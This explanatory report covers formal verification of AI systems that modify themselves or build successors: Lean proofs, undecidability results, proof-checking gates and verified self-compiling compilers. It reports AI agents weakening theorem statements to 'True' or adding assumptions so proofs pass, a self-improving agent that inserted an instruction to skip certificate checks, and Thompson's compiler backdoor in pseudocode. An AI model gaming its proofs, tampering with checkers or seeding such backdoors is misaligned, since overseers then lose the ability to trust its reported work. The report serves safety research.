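# Formal verification of AI systems that build or modify other AI systems

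## What it means to verify an AI system that builds another

Formal verification means giving a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try. Engineers have mostly reserved formal verification for software whose failure would be expensive. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that it meets a formal description of what it must do.

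A newer use of formal verification is to check AI systems that other AI systems make. An AI agent may write the software around a model, adjust the program that trains the next model, or rewrite its own instructions. A successor is a system that an AI agent has designed, built or modified, and it may be a later version of the agent itself. Researchers call it self-modification when an agent changes its own program, tools, prompts, permissions or weights.

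Some of this is already routine. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they cover the whole codebase, including any code unrelated to training models. The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. As HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* (2026) notes, the company concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. But volume matters more than productivity for verification, because an engineer who read every line in 2024 would now have eight times as much to read and would have written little of it.

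### What an agent can change

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that make lasting changes to their models, prompts, memories, tools and workflows, and in some cases to the mechanism that governs later changes. For formal verification, it helps to sort these changes by whether they alter an ordinary program.

- The harness is the software around a model that turns its outputs into actions and returns the results. It is an ordinary program, with a fixed text and a defined meaning, and the usual methods of verification apply to it.
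- Training code is an ordinary program too. But a proof that it correctly implements the intended learning algorithm leaves open what the algorithm will go on to learn.
- Tools and permissions settle which programs a successor can call and which files or accounts it can reach. A permission list is data, and an ordinary program enforces it, so both suit verification well. Prompts and stored memories are also data, but they take effect only through the model that reads them.
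- Weights are the learned numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour. Running a network is just arithmetic, so in a narrow sense the weights are a program as well, but nobody wrote it, and it has no lines or named parts to which one could attach a requirement.
- The checker is the program that decides whether to accept a change. It is ordinary software and can be quite small. An agent that can edit it no longer needs a valid proof of anything.

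Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both its own improvement procedure and a second agent that does the tasks. Roesner and Kohno slipped in benchmark tasks that used self-signed certificates, which no outside authority vouches for. The improving agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the certificate check on secure web connections. Successor agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. A proof about the harness alone would have missed this, because the harmful change was a sentence in a prompt. Checking the successors' code could have caught it, since "every connection verifies its certificate" is a requirement one can state for an ordinary program.

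### A program small enough to prove

Suppose a harness gives an agent a budget of computing hours and deducts the hours each job uses. The example below is in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems can write proofs and have them checked automatically.

```
def spend (budget cost : Nat) : Nat := budget - cost

theorem spend_ok (budget cost : Nat) (h : cost ≤ budget) :
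    spend budget cost + cost = budget := by
  unfold spend
  omega
```

The first line is the whole program. `Nat` means the whole numbers from zero up. The theorem gives the specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. This specification is a contract, which consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition, labelled `h`, is that the job needs no more hours than the budget. The postcondition is that the remaining hours plus the hours the job needs equal the original budget.

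The theorem needs the precondition because Lean's subtraction on `Nat` stops at zero. If a job needs 5 hours and the budget is 3, the remaining budget is 0, and 0 + 5 is not 3. Without the precondition, the theorem is false and no proof of it exists. Suppose the programmer had instead specified that the remaining budget is never negative. That holds for every input because a `Nat` cannot be negative, so the program would have a valid proof and still accept the 5-hour job.

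The last two lines are the proof. `unfold` replaces `spend` with its definition, and `omega` calls a solver for whole-number arithmetic, a program that searches for a solution to a logical formula or reports that none exists. Here it searches for a budget and a cost that satisfy the precondition but break the postcondition, derives a contradiction, and turns that into a proof. The kernel, the small part of the proof assistant on which its verdict depends, then checks each step of the proof. *Lean*, MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes this arrangement as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. A bug in `omega` might produce a bad proof, but the kernel would reject it.

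Some verification tools rely on a solver's verdict without such a kernel to check it, which causes problems when code changes often, as it does when an AI agent keeps rewriting it. Leonardo de Moura created the solver Z3 before he started Lean, and Microsoft used Z3 to find thousands of software defects. But Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, recalls that the proofs were too brittle for verifying whole programs, because a minor edit to the code could make the solver's search fail.

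The theorem covers one deduction. To cover a whole run, one needs an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so that it always holds. Say the budget begins at 100 hours and the harness keeps a running total of hours spent. The invariant is

remaining + spent = 100.

The equation remaining + spent = 100 holds at the start, because 100 + 0 = 100. If it holds before a job that uses *c* units, and at least *c* units remain, then it holds afterwards, because (remaining − *c*) + (spent + *c*) is the same sum. It therefore holds after any number of jobs. Invariants are attractive for systems that change many times because nobody has to check the jobs one by one.

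The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved correct. Here it includes the kernel, the compiler that turns `spend` into machine instructions, the hardware, and the accuracy of the reported cost. If a job reports 2 hours and uses 20, the system can overspend even though the theorem still holds. Russell and colleagues write the general form of a verification theorem for an agent as a conditional: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A verified agent can therefore still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement.

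### Why checking is easier than finding

A formal proof is finite, and every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The kernel only has to check the steps it is given, while the prover has to find them. If there are ten plausible moves at each of thirty steps, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences, but checking one that works takes only thirty steps. The gap is still enormous in practice, though it is less extreme than this because good provers, human or otherwise, avoid most dead ends, and checking a single step can involve a long calculation.

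No program can decide, for every other program, whether it meets a given requirement about its behaviour. Verification avoids this problem by requiring the builder to find a proof and deliver it with the code. The proof checker only has to check that proof, and it rejects code that arrives without a valid one. It will therefore reject some correct programs because their builders could not find a proof.

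### Proofs have become cheap

For most of the field's history, formal verification stayed a speciality because proofs took so much work to find. That has changed quickly. In 2025 Bursuc and colleagues, in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave off-the-shelf language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that passed the checker. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language whose verifier uses a solver for most of the proving.

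Those rates are now out of date. In *Lean*, a talk given in March 2026, de Moura (2026) reported that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean, passed the library's test suite, and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Two months later, *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) described a process for verifying production cryptographic code. Tools translate the Rust program into Lean, AI provers supply the proofs, and the Lean kernel checks every proof, so a mistake by the AI cannot make a false theorem pass. But if the translator misrepresents the Rust program, the kernel will check a proof about the wrong thing, so the translator belongs in the trusted base. Both reports concern projects that worked, whereas the 2025 figures are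 success rates over a fixed set of problems, so comparing them does not give a rate of improvement.

The largest examples come from pure mathematics. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, tried to estimate the size of the change. An old rule of thumb allowed forty hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. Cook supposes that a page of research takes twenty times as long, so OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow would take 40 × 20 × 166 = 132,800 person-hours. OpenAI took 17 hours. The factor of twenty is a guess, and the computing for those 17 hours may have been very expensive. But even if the estimate of person-hours is a hundred times too high, the difference in hours is still nearly eightyfold.

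Starting on 7 August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved by conventional means. Anthropic (2026) reports that the proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. The work took eleven days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a community effort to formalise the same theorem since 2024, compiled the code himself.

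On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a previously unproved conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude and published it as a Lean library of about 17 million lines instead of a conventional paper. A Japanese-language news summary, HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), dates the start of serious work to 6 October and the decisive step to 15 November, so the search took about six weeks. By comparison, when the mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran independent checkers on the result, one accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in a little over three minutes. With another checker, five of the 175,187 modules initially hit a limit on the number of computation steps, but they passed after Sutherland raised it.

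On 21 November the communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. They had also used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem at the end of Alpöge's library was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Confidence in the proof would mean little without this second check, because a proof checker establishes only that the code proves the statement someone wrote down. A person still has to confirm that the statement is the real problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) points out.

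The proof's standing among mathematicians is less settled than its correctness. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), a statement dated 4 December, calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. The institute has not decided on its million-dollar prize for the problem, and its rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny. In a post quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge wrote of the code, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has cut the proof to about 76,000 lines.

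This is a partly encouraging precedent for verifying successors. People accepted an enormous object that no human had read, without having to judge its builder's reliability, because a small program could check it. But specialists had already agreed on what the Riemann Hypothesis says and had vetted its formal statement in a public library. People verifying a successor will often lack this advantage, since there is no agreed statement of what it means for a successor AI system to be safe.

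### What one would want to know about a successor

The methods above can show whether this successor meets its specification if the change touches only ordinary programs. Proofs are now easy enough to produce that people seek them for code they would once have only tested. Both the specification and the proof become much harder to produce when the change touches the weights.

A result verified for one successor may not hold after the next change, so one also wants to know whether all later successors will meet the specification. Russell and colleagues singled out as a research topic the verifiability of systems that "modify, extend, or improve themselves, possibly many times in succession". The budget example suggests looking for an invariant that every replacement of one program by another must preserve. But a replacement can also replace the machinery meant to preserve the invariant, and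 Pu and colleagues warn that a change to the improvement mechanism may invalidate earlier verification results. Russell and colleagues also pointed out that, as a matter of logic, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot be used in the obvious way to establish that an equally powerful one is reliable.

A machine-checked proof can, in principle, let people trust a verification result without trusting the builder, because the proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it. Programmers have written versions of Lean's proof-checking kernel in several languages because, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. But the proof justifies that trust only if the builder cannot choose the specification, alter the checker, or run a different program from the one the proof describes. An AI agent with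 broad access to its own codebase may be able to do all three.

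## What no verifier can decide about a program that rewrites itself

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can take the text of any program and always report correctly whether it has that behaviour. Logicians call such a property undecidable. One example is whether a program ever sends data over the network. The theorem applies to what a program does, not to how its text reads, so an algorithm can still check whether the text contains a call to the network library.

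### Rice's theorem for a toy agent

In this example, an agent is a program that receives numbered requests and answers each with a command. `wait` takes a number of seconds, `log` adds a line to a record, and `unlock` gives the agent write access to its own checker. An agent is safe if it answers every request and never answers `unlock`. An agent that always answers `wait 1` is safe, and one that always answers `unlock` is not.

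The proof relies on an older result of Alan Turing's. No algorithm can decide, for every program A and input i, whether A eventually stops when it runs on i. This is the halting problem. Now suppose somebody had an algorithm that could decide whether any agent is safe. Given A and i, one could write this agent:

```
def T(request):
    A(i)               # run A on i and ignore the result
    return "wait 1"
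```

If A halts on i, then T answers `wait 1` to every request and is safe. If A runs forever, T never answers and is not safe. The verdict on T would therefore show whether A halts, so an algorithm that decided safety would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The argument would also work if a silent agent counted as safe. T would then return `unlock` instead of `wait 1`, and would be unsafe exactly when A halts. A faster computer would not help, because the argument sets no limit on how long the algorithm may take.

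Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, applies this to AI agents. He describes a standard of conduct as a set of acceptable histories, where a history is a sequence of things the agent perceives and does. He then uses Rice's theorem to show that no general procedure can decide whether an agent always keeps to the standard, a result he calls unsurprising. If an agent can build other agents, the standard has to allow it to build those that will keep to the standard and forbid it to build the rest. Telling them apart is undecidable, so the standard becomes undecidable, and no program could enforce it even one action at a time. Jilk suggests that every successor might have to carry the same fixed filter on its actions. That would confine successors to the same kinds of input and output, and he is unsure whether a program could always recognise that an agent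 had installed the filter properly.

### From one version to the next

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a much broader claim in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, an unreviewed single-author preprint. The first half covers systems that stay fixed. For these, Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm for certifying safety can be infallible (never certify an unsafe system), complete (certify every safe one) and tractable (finish in a reasonable time) all at once.

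If the inputs are unlimited, this follows from Rice's theorem. For finite machines, Gumbau Mezquita uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement is true in all finite structures. The proof again relies on the halting problem. One can write a statement that describes a complete run of a given machine as a table of times and memory cells, and a finite table can satisfy it only if the machine halts. One can check a single finite machine exhaustively, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

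The second half lets the system change. Write Φ for the rule by which the system rewrites itself, a computable function that takes the text of a program and returns the text of the next version. Gumbau Mezquita makes three assumptions about Φ:

- If two programs behave identically, so do their successors.
- A program that never answers is unsafe, and so is its successor.
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

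Gumbau Mezquita's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ leaves its safety status unchanged. The reduction is close to the one above. Let q be a safe agent that Φ makes unsafe. Given a program A and an input i, we can build an agent that first runs A on i and then answers as q would. If A halts, this agent behaves just like q, so it is safe and its successor is unsafe. If A runs forever, the agent is silent, so both it and its successor are unsafe and the status has not changed. An algorithm that could decide whether the status changes could therefore solve the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita calls the result Rice's theorem "one level up", since it treats "Φ preserves this program's status" as another property of the program's behaviour.

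### Do the broad conclusions follow?

The theorem is correct, but it does not show, as Gumbau Mezquita concludes, that no algorithm can tell whether the next version will be safe even when the current version is known to be. In the reduction, the agent is safe only if A halts, so anyone who knew it was safe would also know that Φ was about to make it unsafe. The difficulty lies in determining whether the current version is safe. His own example of a suitable Φ turns every program into one that can answer request 0 and is silent on all others. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so one can predict the next version's status without examining the current one.

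A weaker claim is true. Let Φ add one second to every `wait` and replace every `log` with `unlock`, and consider this agent:

```
def S(request):
    finished = run_for(request, A, i)   # run A on i for that many steps
    return "log" if finished else "wait 1"
```

S is safe whatever A does, because it answers every request and never answers `unlock`. But its successor is unsafe exactly when A halts on i. So for this Φ, no algorithm can tell in general which safe programs will stay safe. The conclusion holds for some ways of rewriting a program and fails for others that satisfy the same assumptions.

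Gumbau Mezquita also claims that an algorithm can certify a system's lasting safety only once the system's behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general. In his words, "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever". The Φ just described gives a counterexample. If the first agent always answers `wait 1`, the next version always answers `wait 2`, the one after that `wait 3`, and so on without end. The behaviour never stops changing, but every version is safe, because if one version answers every request with `wait`, so does the next.

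If an agent this dull doesn't count as general, then the claim depends on what "general" means, and the theorem does little to support it. It is also doubtful that a system with fixed behaviour must be narrow. An interpreter, which runs whatever program it receives as input, can compute anything that a computer can, yet its own behaviour never changes in Gumbau Mezquita's sense.

He also considers using a second AI system to check the first. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it checks can monitor only part of that system's behaviour, leaving the system able to misbehave in the rest. If the supervisor can follow everything, it must be as general as the system, and its own future versions need checking too. A third system could supervise the second, but the last supervisor in any such chain would still be uncertified.

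This regress depends on assumptions that do not hold for a proof checker. The tower theorem assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself, but the argument for strong supervisors shows at most that they must be general-purpose programs, and the kernel of a proof assistant can stay fixed. The result about weak supervisors covers only those that judge a system by its answers to finitely many requests. It holds for them because, for any finite set of test requests, some agent behaves well on all of them and answers `unlock` to the next. But a proof checker works from the code. If an agent's one-line program always answers `wait 1`, this is obvious from the code, though no number of sample answers could establish it. The regress can therefore stop at a fixed checker, though people still need some reason to trust that checker.

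### Accepting only what comes with a proof

The main reply to all these results is that they rule out a procedure that is right about every program, but not a proof that one particular program is safe. Jilk made this point himself in 2016. He worried about the labour, since every revision of the agent would need a new proof, and he thought the burden would stay very high without a breakthrough in theorem proving. AI provers have since removed much of that burden for ordinary code.

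A gate, the program that accepts or rejects changes, can therefore require a valid proof with each change, which is known as proof-carrying code. Such a gate is sound, meaning that it never accepts an unsafe change, if the proof system is sound and the gate runs correctly. It is incomplete because it rejects some safe changes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this kind of verifier can be fast, but considers the loss of those safe changes a drawback.

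Suppose the current agent always answers `wait 1`, and the gate receives two proposed replacements:

```
def R1(request):
    return "wait 2"

def R2(request):
    a, b, c, n = decode(request)
    return "unlock" if a**n + b**n == c**n else "wait 2"
```

Here `decode` turns the request number into three positive whole numbers and an exponent greater than 2, and every such combination comes up for some request. By Fermat's Last Theorem the equation never holds, so R2 always answers `wait 2`, just as R1 does. The gate accepts R1, which comes with a short proof, and rejects R2, which comes without one, although the two agents are equally safe and no test could tell them apart. Now that a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem exists, the builder of R2 could attach it and have a good chance of getting R2 accepted. A better prover could therefore get some of the programs a gate rejects accepted.

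Other safe programs have no proof of safety. Let G be an agent that responds to request number *n* by checking whether any of the first *n* possible texts, in some fixed order, is a valid proof that G is safe. It answers `unlock` if it finds one and `wait 2` otherwise. (Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program refer to its own text.) If a valid proof existed, G would eventually find it and answer `unlock`, which is unsafe, so the proof system would have proved something false. If the proof system is sound, then, no such proof exists. G therefore answers `wait 2` forever and is safe, but a gate that uses this proof system can never accept it.

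A person who trusts the proof system can follow this argument and see that G is safe, but the system cannot reproduce the argument because it would have to prove its own soundness. A similar difficulty arises from Löb's theorem when an agent tries to certify a successor.

Redesigning the gate does not solve the problem. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider any gate that always reaches a verdict and is supposed to accept exactly those updates that improve the agent. They construct an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. Soundness alone is easy to achieve by rejecting every update, as is completeness alone by accepting every update.

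Moser and colleagues also show that a gate that relies on proofs must miss infinitely many real improvements. A program can list every provable improvement by going through all possible proofs. No program can list every real improvement, because some improvements replace an agent that never halts, and no program can list all such agents. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of provable ones would produce a complete list, which is impossible.

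A gate could miss infinitely many improvements and still accept nearly everything an engineer would want to propose. The builder can also help, because the gate rejects programs and not behaviours. Instead of R2 or G, the builder can propose R1, which does the same thing and has a short proof.

When a system will change many times, there is good reason to give up completeness before soundness. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026), another single-author preprint, compares a sound gate with a classifier that sometimes lets an unsafe change through. The classifier's total risk over an endless series of changes stays bounded only if its error rate keeps falling. Under the conditions Scrivens analyses, a classifier whose error rate falls steadily enough accepts only finitely many improvements on average. A sound gate adds no risk when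 it accepts a change, so it can keep accepting them.

### Agents that are certain to halt

If the builder can choose which program to submit, it makes sense to choose a kind that is easy to verify. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose this as a general approach. They accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AI systems, so they suggest starting from a finite set of components proved to be aligned and combining them only by operations proved to preserve alignment.

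Their simplest design filters the agent's output. A judge program inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with one it is known to accept. Applied to R2, the filter would replace `unlock` with `wait 1`. The filtered agent would behave exactly as before, but proving that it never answers `unlock` would not require Fermat's Last Theorem. They recognise that the practical difficulty is writing the judge.

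A filter can act only on a finished output, so Melo and colleagues also want a guarantee that the system halts. An ordinary neural network halts because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, but an agent that calls the network in a loop may not. They suggest a counter that stops the loop after a set number of steps, or a hidden parameter that eventually forces the system into a final state it cannot leave.

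Certainty that a system will halt is not enough to make its other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues say it is. The agent S above answers every request in finite time, yet no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent of that form will ever answer `log`. The number of possible inputs must also be finite. It is finite in their own example, where a network whose input is *L* bits long has only 2^*L* possible inputs, and one could in principle try them all. For an input of 300 bits, that is about 10⁹⁰ cases. A counter on the whole agent also limits the possible inputs, because an agent that stops after a fixed number of steps can read only a limited amount of input. Melo and colleagues are clear that halting does not make a system aligned and only makes it possible to decide whether it is.

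A time limit also defeats the update that does the opposite of what the gate predicts. Suppose a gate judges each update by what it does within *T* steps. Moser and colleagues point out that the gate itself takes more than *T* steps to run, so an update that runs the gate first cannot finish in time to earn a good score. The gate can then be both sound and complete, but only about behavior within *T* steps.

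Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite machines that halt does not solve the problem. He is right that an exhaustive check covers only one finite configuration and that a system that rewrites itself may move to another. The guarantee would have to hold in every finite configuration, and he argues that Trakhtenbrot's theorem makes this undecidable. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, rules out only an algorithm that works for every statement. A particular statement can still have a proof that covers all finite sizes. The Lean theorem about `spend` holds for every budget, and the proof about the waiting agent holds for every version it will produce.

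## Proving a property for every generation: the compiler that compiles itself

The agent that only ever waits is a toy example, but some real programs also produce their own successors, and compilers have done so for decades. A compiler translates source code, the text that a person or an AI agent writes, into a binary, a file of instructions that a processor can run. Because a compiler has source code too, it can translate its own source into the binary of the next compiler.

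In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala proposes compilers as a test case for AI systems that improve themselves. People largely agree on what a correct compiler does, and improving compilers is commercially valuable. Compilers such as XLA and Triton produce the code that runs AI models, so with a better compiler the same work can run on fewer chips and in fewer data centres.

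### What a correct compiler guarantees

Suppose a program doubles a whole number *x*. The processor can multiply *x* by 2, add *x* to itself, or shift the binary digits of *x* one place to the left. All three give the same answer, so a correct compiler may use any of them and will normally use the fastest.

CompCert, a compiler for the language C, comes with a machine-checked theorem of this kind. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, state it formally in describing how they moved CompCert from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean. In words:

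for every source program *p* and output *a*, if compile(*p*) succeeds and returns *a*, then every observable behaviour of *a* matches a behaviour of *p*.

Observable behaviour covers what a program exchanges with the outside world and whether it halts. The theorem applies only when compilation succeeds, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. C does not define what happens when a program makes certain errors, such as reading past the end of an array. Once the source program makes such an error, the theorem no longer restricts what the compiled program does.

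There is some evidence that the proof is worth having. When Yang and colleagues systematically tested C compilers in 2011, the verified part of CompCert was the only one in which they found no flaws (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019, *The verified CakeML compiler backend*). Kanabar (2023) counted only two general-purpose compilers with end-to-end proofs, CompCert and CakeML.

### From one compiler to the next

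Call a binary correct if everything it outputs behaves as the source program does. The argument that correctness survives self-compilation goes like this:

1. We start with a correct binary, B₀.
2. An engineer or an AI agent writes the source of a better compiler, S₁, and proves the compiler theorem for it. Any binary that behaves as S₁ does is therefore correct.
3. B₀ compiles S₁ into a new binary, B₁. Because B₀ is correct, B₁ behaves as S₁ does, so B₁ is correct too.

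B₁ can now compile S₂, and so on. By induction, every binary in the series is correct. As Chlipala observes, self-compilation needs no special theorem. The ordinary theorem covers every source program, including the compiler.

People have to do some of the work only once: define the source language and the processor's instructions, state the theorem, and establish that B₀ is correct. The reasoning that leads from one binary to the next also stays the same. But each new source needs its own proof that it describes a correct compiler. All these proofs can use the same proof system and checker, because the compiler only translates programs and never has to reason about proofs, whether its own or its successor's.

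Recompiling a compiler from unchanged source requires no new proof, but it brings little improvement. Suppose S is the source code of a deterministic compiler, and an old, weak compiler compiles S into the binary B₁. B₁ generates good code but runs slowly, because the old compiler generated its instructions. Compiling S with B₁ therefore produces a fast binary, B₂. Compiling S with B₂ produces B₂ again, bit for bit, because B₁ and B₂ behave identically. Further improvement requires either new source code or a compiler that searches for better code until a time limit, since a faster binary can search further in the same time.

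### Making the next proof cheaper

The first verified version of CompCert took about three person-years of work spread over five years, according to Wang and colleagues.

One way to reduce the burden is to prove a checker correct instead of the code that changes most. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote under Rinard's supervision in 34 days, proofs included. Each optimisation in Axon produces a rewritten program and a certificate, which a simple checker uses to confirm that the rewritten program behaves as the original did. Claude Code proved this checker correct. If the checker rejects a certificate, Axon discards that optimisation, so a faulty optimiser can make the compiled program slower but cannot make it wrong. The agent once wrote and deployed a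 new rule for assigning values to the processor's registers within several minutes, with no new proof.

The basic translation steps in Axon have full proofs, including a proof that the compiler always produces output for a well-formed program. This rules out a compiler that rejects everything. An agent would still need a new proof to change these steps or the certificate checker.

AI agents can increasingly supply that too. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve CompCert in Rocq and another 24 to improve their Lean version, on condition that the end-to-end theorem still held. It succeeded in both cases. Across 29 small test programs, code compiled by the best Lean candidate took 11.7% less time to run than code compiled by the original CompCert. The best Rocq candidate achieved a 2.3% reduction. On ten inputs from a standard industry benchmark, the reductions were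 6.9% and 2.2%. The comparison between Lean and Rocq is weak evidence, because the agent made only one attempt in each and some of the difference was there at the start.

An agent may weaken the theorem it is supposed to prove. Wang and colleagues' agents translated the definitions and theorem statements from Rocq to Lean before reconstructing the proofs. The first audit found that the agents had reduced 1,091 statements to `True`, which is trivial to prove, and that the project still compiled. When a proof became difficult, Rinard's agent similarly weakened conclusions, added assumptions, or left parts unproved and gave a reason why this was acceptable. The induction works only if every version proves the same theorem, so someone has to prevent the agent from changing the statement, or at least compare it with the original each time.

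### How CakeML compiled itself

So far the argument rests on the assumption that the first binary is correct. A proof about source code cannot establish this by itself, because the source still has to be translated into machine instructions, usually by a compiler that has not been proved correct.

Kumar, Myreen and colleagues (2014), in *CakeML*, found a way around this, and to their knowledge theirs was the first verified compiler to compile itself. CakeML is a programming language derived from Standard ML, and its compiler accepts programs in that language. They worked in the proof assistant HOL4:

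1. They wrote the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4's logic and proved it correct.
2. A tool translated the function into CakeML source code and proved that the source computes the same function.
3. HOL4 then evaluated the compiler on that source. It did so by logical inference, so the result was a theorem of the form compile(source) = output.
4. By the compiler's correctness theorem, this output behaves as the source does, and therefore as the original function does. A further verified translation turned it into machine code for x86-64 processors.

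The theorem is therefore about the actual machine code, with no ordinary compiler between the proof and the binary. Kumar and colleagues used a separate method that also yields proofs to produce some other parts, such as the garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory.

Their final theorem covers a system that reads declarations, compiles and runs them, and prints the results. If the machine starts with the right code and memory, the system finishes with output that the definition of CakeML permits, runs forever with permitted output, or stops with an out-of-memory error. A system that always ran out of memory would satisfy the theorem, so testing is needed to show that CakeML is useful as well as correct.

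CakeML has since become a more realistic compiler. The version that Tan and colleagues describe passes each program through 12 intermediate languages, so that every step is small enough to verify, and generates code for five kinds of processor (CakeML's website now lists six). It can still fail on a correct program if a jump in the machine code is too long to encode, though none of their benchmark programs triggered this. Other projects reuse CakeML's proofs. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) presents a compiler for a lower-level language. This compiler uses the later stages of CakeML's, so its developers had to verify only the new stages and connect them to the existing theorem.

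CompCert cannot compile itself because it accepts C but is written in Rocq's own language. Instead, one tool converts it from Rocq to OCaml, and an OCaml compiler turns the result into a working binary. Both tools belong to the trusted base. The Lean version, CompCert4Lean, has a similar difficulty. Lean's compiler generates C, so CompCert4Lean might be able to compile some of the C generated from its own source, but the step from Lean to C would still lack a proof.

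CakeML's trusted base includes HOL4 and the formal models of the language and the processor. HOL4 is written in ML, but *Metamath Zero* (2019) points out that CakeML did not support enough of ML to compile it. The compiler that produced the running copy of HOL4 is therefore still a possible source of error.

### A corrupted builder that leaves no trace

Ken Thompson showed in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust", how much depends on the first binary. Chlipala uses the lecture as an early example of the dynamics that worry AI safety researchers. Suppose an attacker wants a secret way past the program that checks passwords and can alter the compiler once. The altered version looks like this:

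```
def compile(source):
    if is_login_program(source):
        source = add_backdoor(source)
    if is_compiler(source):
        source = add_these_two_checks(source)
    return honest_compile(source)
```

The attacker compiles this, installs the resulting binary everywhere, and then restores the compiler's original source. Anyone who later compiles that clean source with the installed binary gets another corrupted compiler, which will corrupt the next one. The login program's source is also clean, but the compiled program has a backdoor. Someone would have to examine the machine code to find the backdoor.

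A proof of the compiler's source would not help, because the source is already correct. The induction fails because the first binary is incorrect, so the compiler it produces may not behave as the source specifies. An AI agent with access to a build system would need only one opportunity to corrupt the binary. The bad instruction that spread through successive versions of Hyperagents was at least in a prompt, where someone could have read it.

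Reproducible builds are a partial defence. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical binary, as Hatta (2026) explains in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*. Projects such as Debian and NixOS have put considerable work into this because it lets outsiders detect a compromised build server. But it does not detect Thompson's attack, because everyone who uses the same corrupted compiler will get the same corrupted binary.

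David A. Wheeler's answer, which he published in 2005, is to bring in a compiler from elsewhere. He called the method diverse double-compiling. Let A be the suspect binary, S its supposed source, and T a second compiler with an independent origin:

1. Compile S with T to get X.
2. Compile S with X to get Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X's instructions will look quite different from A's because T generated them, but X should behave as S specifies. If A is clean and was compiled from S by an earlier clean copy of itself, then Y and A are both the output of the algorithm in S when its input is S, so they must be identical, for the same reason that B₂ reproduced itself above. If A contains Thompson's extra checks, Y will differ from A unless T carries the same corruption. T can be old and slow as long as it compiles S correctly. A mismatch does not prove an attack, since a harmless difference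 such as a timestamp in the file would also cause one.

A match is strong evidence that the binary corresponds to the source, but the source could still be wrong. A backdoor written openly in S will also appear in Y. A proof about S can exclude such a backdoor if the specification rules it out, and CakeML's method extends the proof to the binary without a second compiler. Diverse double-compiling, however, works for compilers that nobody has verified. It would also work for a compiler like CompCert4Lean, whose proof covers only the source, if the compiler's whole build were reproducible.

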